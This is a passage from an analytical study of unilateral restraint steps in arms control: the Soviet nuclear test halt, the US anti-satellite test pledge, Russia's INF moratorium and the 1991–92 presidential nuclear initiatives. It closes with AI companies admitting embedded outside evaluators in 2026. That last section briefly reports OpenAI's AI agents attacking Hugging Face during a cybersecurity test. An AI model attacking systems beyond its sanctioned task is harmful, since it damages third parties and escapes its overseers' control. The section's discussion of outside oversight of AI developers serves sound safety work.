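Gorbachev repeatedly renewed the halt, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. In January 1986 he extended it to the end of March, and in March he said it would last until the next American test, which took place on 10 April. The Soviet news agency Tass declared the halt over the following day, but after the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month Gorbachev renewed it until 6 August. On 18 August he extended it to the end of the year. In December the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American explosion of 1987, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. That explosion came in February. By then the United States had carried out more than 20 tests since the halt began, according to Bidgood and Revill.

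Osgood had asked initiators to continue for a considerable time without an answer, and few governments have done so for longer than Gorbachev's did. But Gorbachev set a new deadline or condition at each renewal, so the policy regularly looked as if it was about to lapse. The renewals also served as publicity. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS 1986), an American agency that monitored foreign media, thought the August extension was aimed mainly at Western critics of Reagan's refusal, as a way to put more pressure on his administration.

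### Why Washington kept testing

Reagan's first explanation was timing. In remarks of 5 August, published by the Reagan Library (1985), he said the Soviet Union had finished testing its SS-18, SS-24 and SS-25 missiles and might try to "sneak in" a couple more tests before the halt began. The United States had not yet begun testing for Midgetman, a small missile meant to match the newer Soviet ones, so a mutual halt would stop the Americans from catching up.

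There was some basis for this. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981, while the Soviet Union's programme had slowed and produced only one new missile project in the whole decade. Some American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before it stopped, in which case it gave up very little by pausing for five months.

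Reagan added that a permanent ban "would be fine" once the United States had completed its own tests, though he could not say when that would be. By December he had dropped this suggestion and concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for its security, which gave the programme no end date. In a statement of 19 December, also held by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House said that tests kept the arsenal reliable, safe and credible, and described a complete ban as a long-term aim for a time when nuclear deterrence mattered less. Bad timing therefore explains only part of the refusal, because a Soviet halt that began a year earlier or later would have met the same objection.

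The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop a missile shield, gave him another reason to continue testing. Some of his officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the programme, and Bidgood and Revill found some support for this suspicion. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on nuclear tests could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons, which use beams instead of projectiles.

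The administration also argued that it could not verify a halt. This problem tended to be confused with that of verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which both countries had signed but not ratified. Verifying a complete halt only requires detecting explosions, but verifying the treaty also required measuring them, because it allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons. In October 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* cited an official margin of error of 200% in monitoring Soviet tests. Such an error could hide a serious breach of the threshold, but it mattered much less for a moratorium. *Time* pointed out that seismic instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground explosions.

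Small tests could still escape detection, and American officials also worried that the Soviet Union would prepare secretly and then suddenly resume testing. It had ended the previous moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions in several weeks. Seismometers would have recorded a repetition, but only after the secret preparations were complete and while American test crews were still getting ready. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, recalled that many in the administration were determined "never to be taken in again".

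Gorbachev made things worse by sending his letter only a day before his public statement, which Matlock called the usual Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. American officials dismissed the halt as a "grandstand call", but the White House acted in much the same way. On 29 July, shortly before Gorbachev's statement appeared, a White House spokesman invited Soviet experts to bring their own instruments to Nevada and measure an American test. The text at the Reagan Library (1985) describes the invitation as unconditional and "a unilateral step". Tass called it a distraction.

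Each government had made an unconditional offer that suited its own position, and each treated the other's as propaganda. In *Reply to Gorbachev's Letter of July 28, 1985*, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, noted that the administration had publicly rejected the halt before Reagan formally answered the letter. Osgood's rules let a rival choose how to respond, so the Nevada invitation could have counted as a small reply. But the Soviet Union wanted the tests to stop, and observing one would have implied that testing could continue.

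### What the halt may have produced

On 16 July 1986, almost a year into the halt, the two governments agreed that their experts would discuss nuclear testing without preconditions. The White House spokesman Edward Djerejian announced the agreement in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian* (1986). The experts met six times in the following year. In September 1987 the governments agreed to begin full negotiations, and in 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The threshold treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful explosions entered into force in December 1990.

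It is unclear how much of this to credit to Gorbachev's halt, because the talks followed an American agenda. Reagan had proposed an exchange of visits to test sites in September 1984, six months before Gorbachev took office, and the treaties that eventually came into force allowed tests to continue. The records do show one direct effect, which is that American officials hurried to issue the Nevada invitation after receiving the letter of 28 July, so that they could present it as a counter to the Soviet move. Without the halt, Washington might have made the same offer later or more quietly.

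The most unusual result came from outside both governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side's scientists could set up seismic stations near the other's main test site. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. The Soviet halt was still in force, so they had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. They measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. Both determine how small an explosion a distant station can detect, and the rock also affects estimates of an explosion's size. After Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during tests.

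By allowing the stations, the Soviet government let foreigners with instruments work near one of its most secret military sites. This was harder to dismiss than another promise, because a government planning secret tests would have been taking a needless risk. The stations were still not an official inspection, and a private group could not have certified Soviet compliance.

Soviet statements on inspection changed during the same months. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in November 1985 Gorbachev departed from a prepared speech to suggest a test ban with some international verification. By December 1986 his government said it would accept inspections on its territory. A year later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let each side inspect the other's missile bases. The halt may have influenced Soviet policy on inspection more than American policy,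 since Gorbachev could not keep asking the United States to join without answering its objection about verification. Time magazine offered a different explanation in its coverage then, that Soviet leaders had become more flexible because they feared Reagan's missile shield and hoped a test ban would stop it.

Broader claims about what the halt achieved depend more on hindsight. Alan Collins, a scholar of the period whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argued that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western distrust. Goldstein and Freeman thought the halt had improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and "a few" officials in the administration. Any effect on opinion is hard to isolate because Gorbachev was also meeting Reagan, proposing deep cuts in weapons and loosening controls at home.

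Persistence is still some evidence of sincerity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American official gave a 30% chance that Gorbachev sincerely wanted to end testing. The official thinks a sincere leader would announce a five-month halt 90% of the time and an insincere one 70% of the time, since both have just finished a series of tests. The announcement raises the official's estimate only to about 36%. If a sincere leader who had announced the halt would continue it for 19 months 60% of the time, and an insincere one 20% of the time, seeing it last that long raises the estimate to about 62%. The longer halt is better evidence because a leader who wanted to develop new weapons would be losing more by then.

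### The anti-satellite commitment of 2022

On 18 April 2022 the United States committed not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles fly up from Earth and smash into a satellite without entering orbit. The fragments can remain in orbit for years and hit any country's spacecraft. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, China's test of January 2007 created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later.

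The United States gave up little by making this commitment. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, when it hit one of its own in 2008 with a converted missile-defence interceptor. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States had stated no intention since the Cold War of fielding a purpose-built anti-satellite weapon. The commitment covered only destructive tests, so the country could still fire a missile at a simulated target. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes the commitment as confirming a policy that had been implicit since 2008. The United States also relies heavily on satellites for military and civilian uses, so it had more to gain than most countries from keeping orbits clear.

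Other countries joined quickly at first. Canada followed in May 2022, and five more had joined by the end of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). A year later the total was 37, including the United States, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). The foundation's more recent briefing, apparently from 2025, lists 37 countries besides the United States, for a total of 38, only one more than in the 2023 count. The European Union's 27 members, which committed jointly, account for most of the total.

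Only the United States, Russia (counting the Soviet Union), China and India have ever destroyed a satellite in an anti-satellite test. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson wrote in 2026 that the major space powers had still not reciprocated the 2022 moratorium. Neither Russia nor China appears to have joined it since.

The list of 38 countries is therefore a poor measure of how many tests the commitment has prevented. SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* reports that Austria stated when it joined that it had never developed the ability to carry out such a test. A promise like Austria's requires no sacrifice and prevents no tests at present. It is worth somewhat more from countries such as Japan, South Korea or France, which have the rocket technology to develop an anti-satellite weapon later and would have to break their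 word to test one.

A wide norm can also make a future test more embarrassing. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the commitment in December 2022, and 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it. In 2025 Italy proposed that states consider making it legally binding. A government whose test scattered debris would now have to answer to customers and neutral states as well as to Washington. But the resolution had no follow-up, while Russia has brought a rival proposal to the United Nations every year since 2014. Under it, states promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, and two more states joined in 2025.

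The American step has some value even if its rivals never match it, because each test a country gives up means less debris for everyone. That differs from a race in which one refusal can wipe out the others' gains. But China and Russia also have satellites to protect, so if they don't test again, they may be avoiding debris rather than following the norm.

Russia's and China's reasons for refusing are less clear. Anti-satellite missiles are particularly useful against a country that depends on satellites, which gives the two countries more reason than the United States to keep developing them. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that destructive tests bring little military advantage. Both countries could also have joined the moratorium and continued tests that destroy nothing. Tong Zhao, a specialist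 on Chinese nuclear policy who also contributed to the UNIDIR annex, attributes the refusals to US sponsorship. He argues that Moscow and Beijing are now more likely to oppose a sensible measure if Washington proposes it than if a third country does, and suggests letting states in the Global South take the lead. His advice conflicts with Osgood's assumption that the initiator should take public credit for its steps.

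### Russia's missile moratorium of 2019

The INF Treaty had banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was withdrawing. The next day President Vladimir Putin said Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there.

The United States and its NATO allies did not believe Putin. They said Russia had already broken the treaty with the 9M729 cruise missile, so in their view he was promising not to do something he had been doing for years. Russia denied the violation and had displayed the missile to foreign representatives in January, but the United States and most of its NATO allies seem to have ignored the event. In October 2020 Putin offered mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, and Russia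 ended it in August 2025.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile analyst writing in the same annex, believes the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, since Russia deployed no such missiles on any meaningful scale before mid-2025. This argument depends on accepting Russia's account of the 9M729. He also acknowledges that Russia may simply have lacked the industrial capacity to build more.

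### What matching would have cost

In all three cases, the rival could argue that the initiator was giving up less than anyone who copied the step would. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, while the United States still had new weapons to test. The United States had already proved that it could destroy a satellite, and it relied on satellites more than its rivals did. If the American accusation was true, Russia already had the missiles that the United States would have had to forgo.

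Disbelief and unequal burdens need different remedies. A government can reduce disbelief by persisting with a step, letting outsiders observe it and talking privately before announcing it. Gorbachev eventually did the first two. These measures do not help if the rival accepts that the step is real but still expects to lose by copying it, which was largely the American position on nuclear tests by December 1985. In 2019 disbelief mattered more, and Russia offered inspections only after the treaty that might have provided a framework for them had ended.

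Bidgood and Revill advise governments to act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, and to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They have in mind the contrast with 1991, when Gorbachev matched American nuclear cuts within days. Their advice is sensible but difficult to follow, since a government chooses the moment partly to suit its own programme. A halt is easiest to justify to its generals at the end of a test series, which is also when a rival has most reason to be suspicious. An initiator can partly make up for this by asking its rival for something other than an identical halt. Gorbachev could have asked the United States for fewer tests, or for notice of each one, which would have let Reagan respond without giving up the tests he thought he needed.

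## The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said on television that the United States would give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. This was a much larger step than Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium, which the United States had refused to match. Gorbachev matched Bush's step on 5 October. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, responded the next day. The four statements became known as the presidential nuclear initiatives.

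Short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons include artillery shells, land mines, depth bombs and warheads for battlefield missiles. Strategic weapons are the long-range missiles and bombers that can reach the other side's homeland. On 31 July 1991, about nine years after negotiations began, Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited strategic weapons. No comparable treaty has ever limited tactical weapons.

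| Announcement | Tactical weapons | Strategic weapons and testing | Offered only if the other side agreed or matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 27 September 1991 | Destroy all ground-launched weapons. Take all weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroy many and store the rest. | Take all bombers off alert, along with the older missiles due to go under START. Cancel two mobile missiles and a new missile for bombers. | A ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. Talks on missile defence and warhead security. |
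| Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Destroy nuclear artillery, mines and warheads for short-range missiles. Store naval and air-defence weapons centrally and destroy some. | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert. Retire three more submarines. Cut to 5,000 warheads, not the 6,000 START allowed. Stop tests for a year. | Destroy all naval tactical weapons. Put the weapons of front-line aircraft into storage. |
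| Bush, 28 January 1992 | No new measures. | End production of the Peacekeeper missile and of a new submarine warhead. Stop at 20 B-2 bombers. Buy no more advanced cruise missiles. | Scrap all Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each Minuteman missile and cut submarine warheads by about a third. |
| Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 | Confirm the destruction of ground-launched weapons. Destroy half of air-defence warheads, a third of naval ones and half of air-launched ones. | End production of two bombers and of existing long-range cruise missiles. Reach the START limit four years early. | Destroy all long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. End submarine combat patrols. |

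Bush made nearly all of his first package unconditional. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, lists only two parts that needed Soviet agreement, the talks and the ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. Bush was more guarded in January 1992, when he ended several production programmes unconditionally but would make the large cuts in deployed missiles only if Russia eliminated every land-based missile with more than one warhead. Strategists consider such missiles especially dangerous in a crisis because one of them, fired first, can destroy several of the enemy's missiles.

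### Three weeks of preparation

Bush was still on holiday in Maine when he ordered aides to start work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. In early September he asked his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, for cuts that the Soviet Union could quickly match. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, published the day after the speech, reports that Cheney's first plan covered only the navy. It would have moved ships' nuclear weapons to bunkers in the United States, where the navy could have retrieved and reloaded them in a crisis.

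Bush rejected this navy plan and asked for one that covered all tactical weapons. His advisers said he wanted something dramatic to show that he was leading the movement towards disarmament. He presumably also saw that a plan limited to the navy would give Gorbachev little reason to destroy Soviet artillery shells and battlefield missiles, the weapons that worried Bush most. Cheney returned with the broader package on 16 September.

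Few people took part in planning the American initiative. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that the State Department had no role until the last moment, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to destroy all of the navy's tactical nuclear weapons. Civilians in Cheney's Defense Department insisted on keeping many cruise missile warheads in storage, where they remained until the government decided to retire them in 2010.

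The group could work quickly because much of the thinking was already done. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had commissioned a study that recommended eliminating nuclear artillery. Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the shells were expensive and unreliable, and that accurate conventional weapons could do most of the same jobs. Cheney's policy staff had strongly opposed the recommendation. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to take nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. Cheney himself thought that weapons based abroad reassured allies, but everyone understood that Bush meant to go ahead, according to an earlier study by Koch that Bidgood and Revill cite.

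The budget was also a reason for the cuts. The federal deficit had reached about $200 billion in 1990, and Bush asked his advisers whether there was anything military they could cut that would also acknowledge a changed world. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding the two mobile missiles and the new bomber missile that Bush then cancelled, so to that extent he was offering Moscow programmes he was already likely to lose. In the same speech he defended the B-2 bomber and missile defence, his two most expensive weapons programmes.

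### Why Bush would not wait for a treaty

On 19 August 1991 hardline Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days. According to Corin, American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup, and the United States was unsure who controlled the nuclear arsenal. Bush said publicly that he did not believe the risk of a nuclear attack had risen, but he said the two countries could do more to handle and dismantle Soviet weapons safely.

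The longer-term danger was that the Soviet Union would break up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan seemed likely to become independent with nuclear weapons on their territory. Tactical weapons were a particular worry because they were small, easy to move and spread over many sites. Sokov and Potter report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize some in the early 1990s. If Bush had proposed treaty talks in September, he would have been negotiating with a government that ceased to exist before the end of the year.

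The fear was partly out of date. According to Corin, the Soviet military shared it and by early 1991 had moved its tactical weapons to Russia from every republic except Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Sokov and Potter agree that the withdrawal had begun but say it was unfinished when Bush spoke.

Those three republics also held strategic weapons. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) counts 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia. Bush's unconditional measures did not cover them, but his proposed ban on land-based missiles with several warheads was meant to help remove them. Officials explained privately that all the long-range missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan were of this type, so a ban would do much to remove nuclear weapons from both.

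### Gorbachev's reply

On the morning of the speech, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow, and Bush telephoned him later that day. Bush also called Yeltsin, with whom he had never before discussed an arms control initiative. The Soviets had only a few hours' notice, and allied leaders received no more. But Gorbachev could ask questions before he had to respond in public, and he approved Bush's plan to express optimism about the Soviet response.

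At midday on 5 October an American delegation arrived in Moscow to explain the initiative and press for a favourable reply. Soviet officials handed its leader the text of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes the transcript of a call that day in which Gorbachev went through his measures with Bush, as Bush had done with him on the day of the American announcement.

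Despite the quick Soviet response, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior political and military officials doubted the American offer was genuine and needed persuading. The savings may have helped, as a Soviet official estimated that month that the measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. The leadership seriously considered giving up nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

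Gorbachev had political reasons to answer quickly. According to World History Commons, the CIA thought the speed and scope of his reply were mainly for American benefit, because he needed to reassert his leadership after the coup. The American step also gave him an argument to the republics that he could not have made alone. Koch suggests that they would have been reluctant to hand over tactical weapons that simply enlarged Russia's arsenal, but more willing if Moscow was going to destroy the weapons in an exchange with the United States. The extract from Chernyaev's diary supports this, since it mentions a committee of ministries and four republics, including Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, to oversee the cuts.

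Some of Gorbachev's concessions gave up less than they appeared to. The three submarines were already due to leave service, and the Soviet Union probably could not have afforded the 6,000 warheads that START allowed. The CIA paper *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, reproduced by The Black Vault, notes that some of the 503 missiles coming off alert were already out of service. The Soviet Union had not tested a nuclear weapon since October 1990. Koch thinks Gorbachev expected the United States to refuse his two conditional offers, one of which would have required it to remove its nuclear bombs from Europe.

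The test moratorium did prompt members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill halting American tests for a year, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite. Bush signed the halt into law in October 1992, and the United States has not resumed testing since. Gorbachev's 19-month moratorium in the 1980s had not led to an American halt.

### How much the two sides cut

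Between December 1990 and December 1994 the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, a cut of just under 49%, which Koch gives as 50%. The United States has not cut its stockpile by so much in so short a time before or since. START did not take effect until December 1994, so no treaty obliged the United States to make these cuts.

The initiatives do not account for the whole reduction, however. The count starts nine months before Bush's speech, and the United States was already retiring several kinds of tactical weapon and preparing for START. Corin cites estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler that the United States had 7,165 tactical weapons in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. Even if that entire drop of about 5,500 came before 1995, it would be little more than half of the fall in the whole stockpile. Unless Handler's first figure is too low, much of the fall must have been in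 strategic weapons.

The cuts to American forces overseas are easier to trace to the speech. The United States brought home about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 Lance missile warheads from Europe, and destroyed them along with another 400 warheads already at home. By July 1992 it had removed its last nuclear weapons from South Korea. NATO announced in mid-October 1991 that it would also greatly reduce the number of nuclear bombs it kept in Europe, and the press reported that it would cut about 1,400 bombs by half.

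Soviet figures are much less certain. Handler put the tactical arsenal at between 15,000 and 21,700 warheads in 1991 and at 3,590 a decade later. Adding the American cuts gives a combined reduction of between about 16,900 and 23,600. Corin's total of perhaps 17,000 is at the bottom of that range. Sokov and Potter gave a figure of at least 25,000 in 2018, which probably includes later cuts. Even the lowest of these estimates is larger than the cuts any treaty had achieved.

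For Bush's immediate purpose, the weapons' location mattered more than their number. By the spring of 1992 the Russian military had withdrawn all tactical nuclear weapons from the other former Soviet republics. Not all of this can be credited to the initiative, since the withdrawal had started without it, but the last and most politically difficult part took place after the exchange.

### What neither side could check

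The initiatives had no legal force and provided for no inspections. The two governments did not exchange figures for how many tactical weapons each had at the start. They agreed to send each other progress reports, but the Russian reports became less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. From 1997 the two sides shared percentages through a NATO-Russia council, until the Kosovo war ended this sharing in 1999.

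In 2004 Russia said it had eliminated 75% of Soviet tactical weapons, but how many that leaves depends on how many there were in 1991. Handler's estimates for that year would leave anything from 3,750 to about 5,400 weapons. The difference is about the size of the entire American tactical arsenal in 2001. In a November 1991 assessment, partly reproduced by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would destroy almost 75% of the Soviet tactical stockpile if he kept them, but doubted that he could. Russia's 2004 figure is almost exactly the same, but nobody outside its government can confirm it.

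American figures were also confusing. According to Handler, the United States had promised to eliminate its whole stock of 850 Lance warheads, but official documents showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. The United States was not cheating by destroying more warheads than it was thought to have, but a suspicious rival would wonder what else was missing from the count.

A longer dispute concerned the phrase "central storage". The Americans understood it to mean depots far from the bases where ships and aircraft operated. The Russians meant any depot under the Defence Ministry directorate that guards nuclear weapons, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the directorate's head, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said Russia no longer carried tactical weapons on its ships and submarines but could do so again "if necessary". The United States could do the same as long as it kept its cruise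 missile warheads. American officials thought bringing the fleet home and rearming it might take three weeks. A Russian ship moored near its warheads could presumably be rearmed sooner.

Both sides also missed their deadlines. The United States planned to finish by 1998 but finished five years late, in 2003, apparently because it lacked money and dismantling capacity. Russia planned to finish by 2000, but in 2004 its diplomats were still calling the work "almost complete". Six months later the Foreign Ministry described the initiatives as a gesture of goodwill that did not bind Russia. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia had destroyed all its warheads for ground-launched weapons, and that the 75% cut exceeded the 64% that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised. In February 2018 the Foreign Ministry called the initiatives "fully relevant".

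Sokov and Potter infer that Russia most likely completed the promised cuts two or three years after it announced that it was not bound to make them. If so, its official position changed with its relations with Washington while the number of weapons kept falling. This is reassuring about the 1990s cuts, but it also suggests that Russia did not make them because of the promise. Old warheads are expensive to guard and maintain, so Russia had reason to dispose of them whatever it had told the Americans.

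Gorbachev had offered a remedy in October 1991, when he proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the United States was not prepared to start talks. Refusing to let treaty talks delay the first cuts made sense that autumn. It is harder to see why Washington did not return to the proposal after the emergency had passed, while Yeltsin's government was still cooperative. In 1997 President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that talks on a further START treaty would include tactical weapons, but those talks ended in 2000 without result.

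Everyone Koch interviewed for her study considered the initiatives a success, partly because the United States had been willing to make the cuts alone. Several had worked on the policy, so their verdict is not surprising. Their reasoning still holds for the American cuts, but it does not apply to Soviet weapons, which were the main reason Bush had asked for a response.

### How far this was GRIT

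Bush followed several of Osgood's rules. He announced his measures before carrying them out, invited a response without demanding one, and promised to act either way. The United States then continued the measures for twelve years, while Russia gradually stopped reporting. Bush also kept the ability to retaliate. A single Trident submarine, of a class not affected by the first package, could still have destroyed the 50 largest Soviet cities.

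Osgood graduated steps by risk, so a first step as large as Bush's could still fit GRIT. Bush gave up thousands of weapons at very little risk. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance whose large armies the weapons were meant to offset, had dissolved that year, and the 1991 Gulf War had shown how well American conventional weapons worked.

Bush's second round fits Osgood's strategy less well. Osgood wanted the initiator to answer a good response with a somewhat bolder step. The second round did reach strategic weapons, but Bush made its boldest part conditional, returning to bargaining where the United States expected to lose by acting alone. That offer led within a year to a treaty, START II, which never came into force.

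GRIT is also meant to change the mind of a rival who expects hostility, and by 1991 much of that change had already happened. The two governments had jointly called for an end to arms supplies to Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Some Soviet officials still suspected a trick, but Gorbachev did not need persuading. According to the National Security Archive, Bush's initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. On that view Bush was reciprocating late, and Gorbachev, who had kept making offers through the 1980s, has a better claim to be the initiator in Osgood's sense. But the Soviet position had weakened so much by then that it is hard to know whether his persistence or his country's decline moved Washington.

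In 1991, each side was probably better off without most of its tactical weapons even if the other kept its own, so in terms of the payoffs described earlier, this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. The collapsing Soviet Union was also in no position to exploit American restraint. Critics therefore argue that both sides would have made the cuts anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian parliamentarian and arms control specialist, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to dismantle would have become obsolete and disappeared in any case.

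He may be right about the eventual numbers, but there is good evidence that the American step affected what the Soviet Union promised and when. Gorbachev's tactical measures followed Bush's list closely, from artillery shells to naval weapons, and he announced them eight days later over the doubts of his own officials. The country was about to break apart, and a delay of even a year could have left some of those weapons with new governments or outside any government's control.

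### Attempts to do it again

American presidents tried the method twice more with Russia. In November 2001 George W. Bush told President Vladimir Putin that the United States would cut its nuclear arsenal by two thirds. He cited his father's initiatives and proposed that both countries make such cuts without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty. The resulting Moscow Treaty of 2002 was binding, but it was so short that it read like a joint statement, and it had no verification provisions of its own.

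In January 2013 President Barack Obama proposed that the United States and Russia reduce their strategic warheads by about a third, to 1,000 each, through a joint declaration that would not need the Senate's approval. Russia refused to consider lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter think Russian officials prefer negotiated, binding agreements and mistrust informal ones. Koch adds that many of them reportedly remember the initiatives of 1991 and 1992 as a product of their country's weakness.

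## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after withdrawing its general promise to pause, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced this transparency step, which rivals could copy, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff.

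Bringing in outside evaluators was the first part of a three-part plan to slow AI progress. Anthropic could do this without anyone else's consent, and Amodei wrote that it was "unilaterally committing to this step now". The other two parts, which did need others' consent, were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. The evaluators would also help prepare for that coordination, since rivals can hardly agree to slow down if nobody can check that they have.

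Amodei gave two reasons for acting then. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and during a cybersecurity test in July, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

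### The replies in September

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day that his company would do the same, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts on his Substack, thezvi. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, supported Amodei's wider call for a slowdown too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it.

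Amodei departed from Osgood's rule against demanding a response by also calling on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic. Anthropic's promise was still unilateral, since it did not depend on what governments did, but a suspicious rival could see his call as an attempt to make Anthropic's practice compulsory. Amodei mentioned in the essay that his calls for regulation had already led people to accuse the company of wanting rules that suited it.

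On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This promise is looser than the one Amodei and Altman had made, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor for a brief review. The Accord therefore gave OpenAI a second, easier standard to meet. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) said that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry".

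### What Anthropic gave its evaluators

In September Anthropic named its first choice, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. The choice was not reassuring, because Accenture already had business ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

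On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

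Anthropic seems to have made concessions to reach these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

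Even METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic excluded architecture because it judged that such information had a high risk of leaking. This exclusion matters for safety as well as commerce, because an evaluator who cannot see the architecture could miss changes that make AI systems harder to understand and control. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers at OpenAI had warned their employer about possible new architectures that would have this effect.

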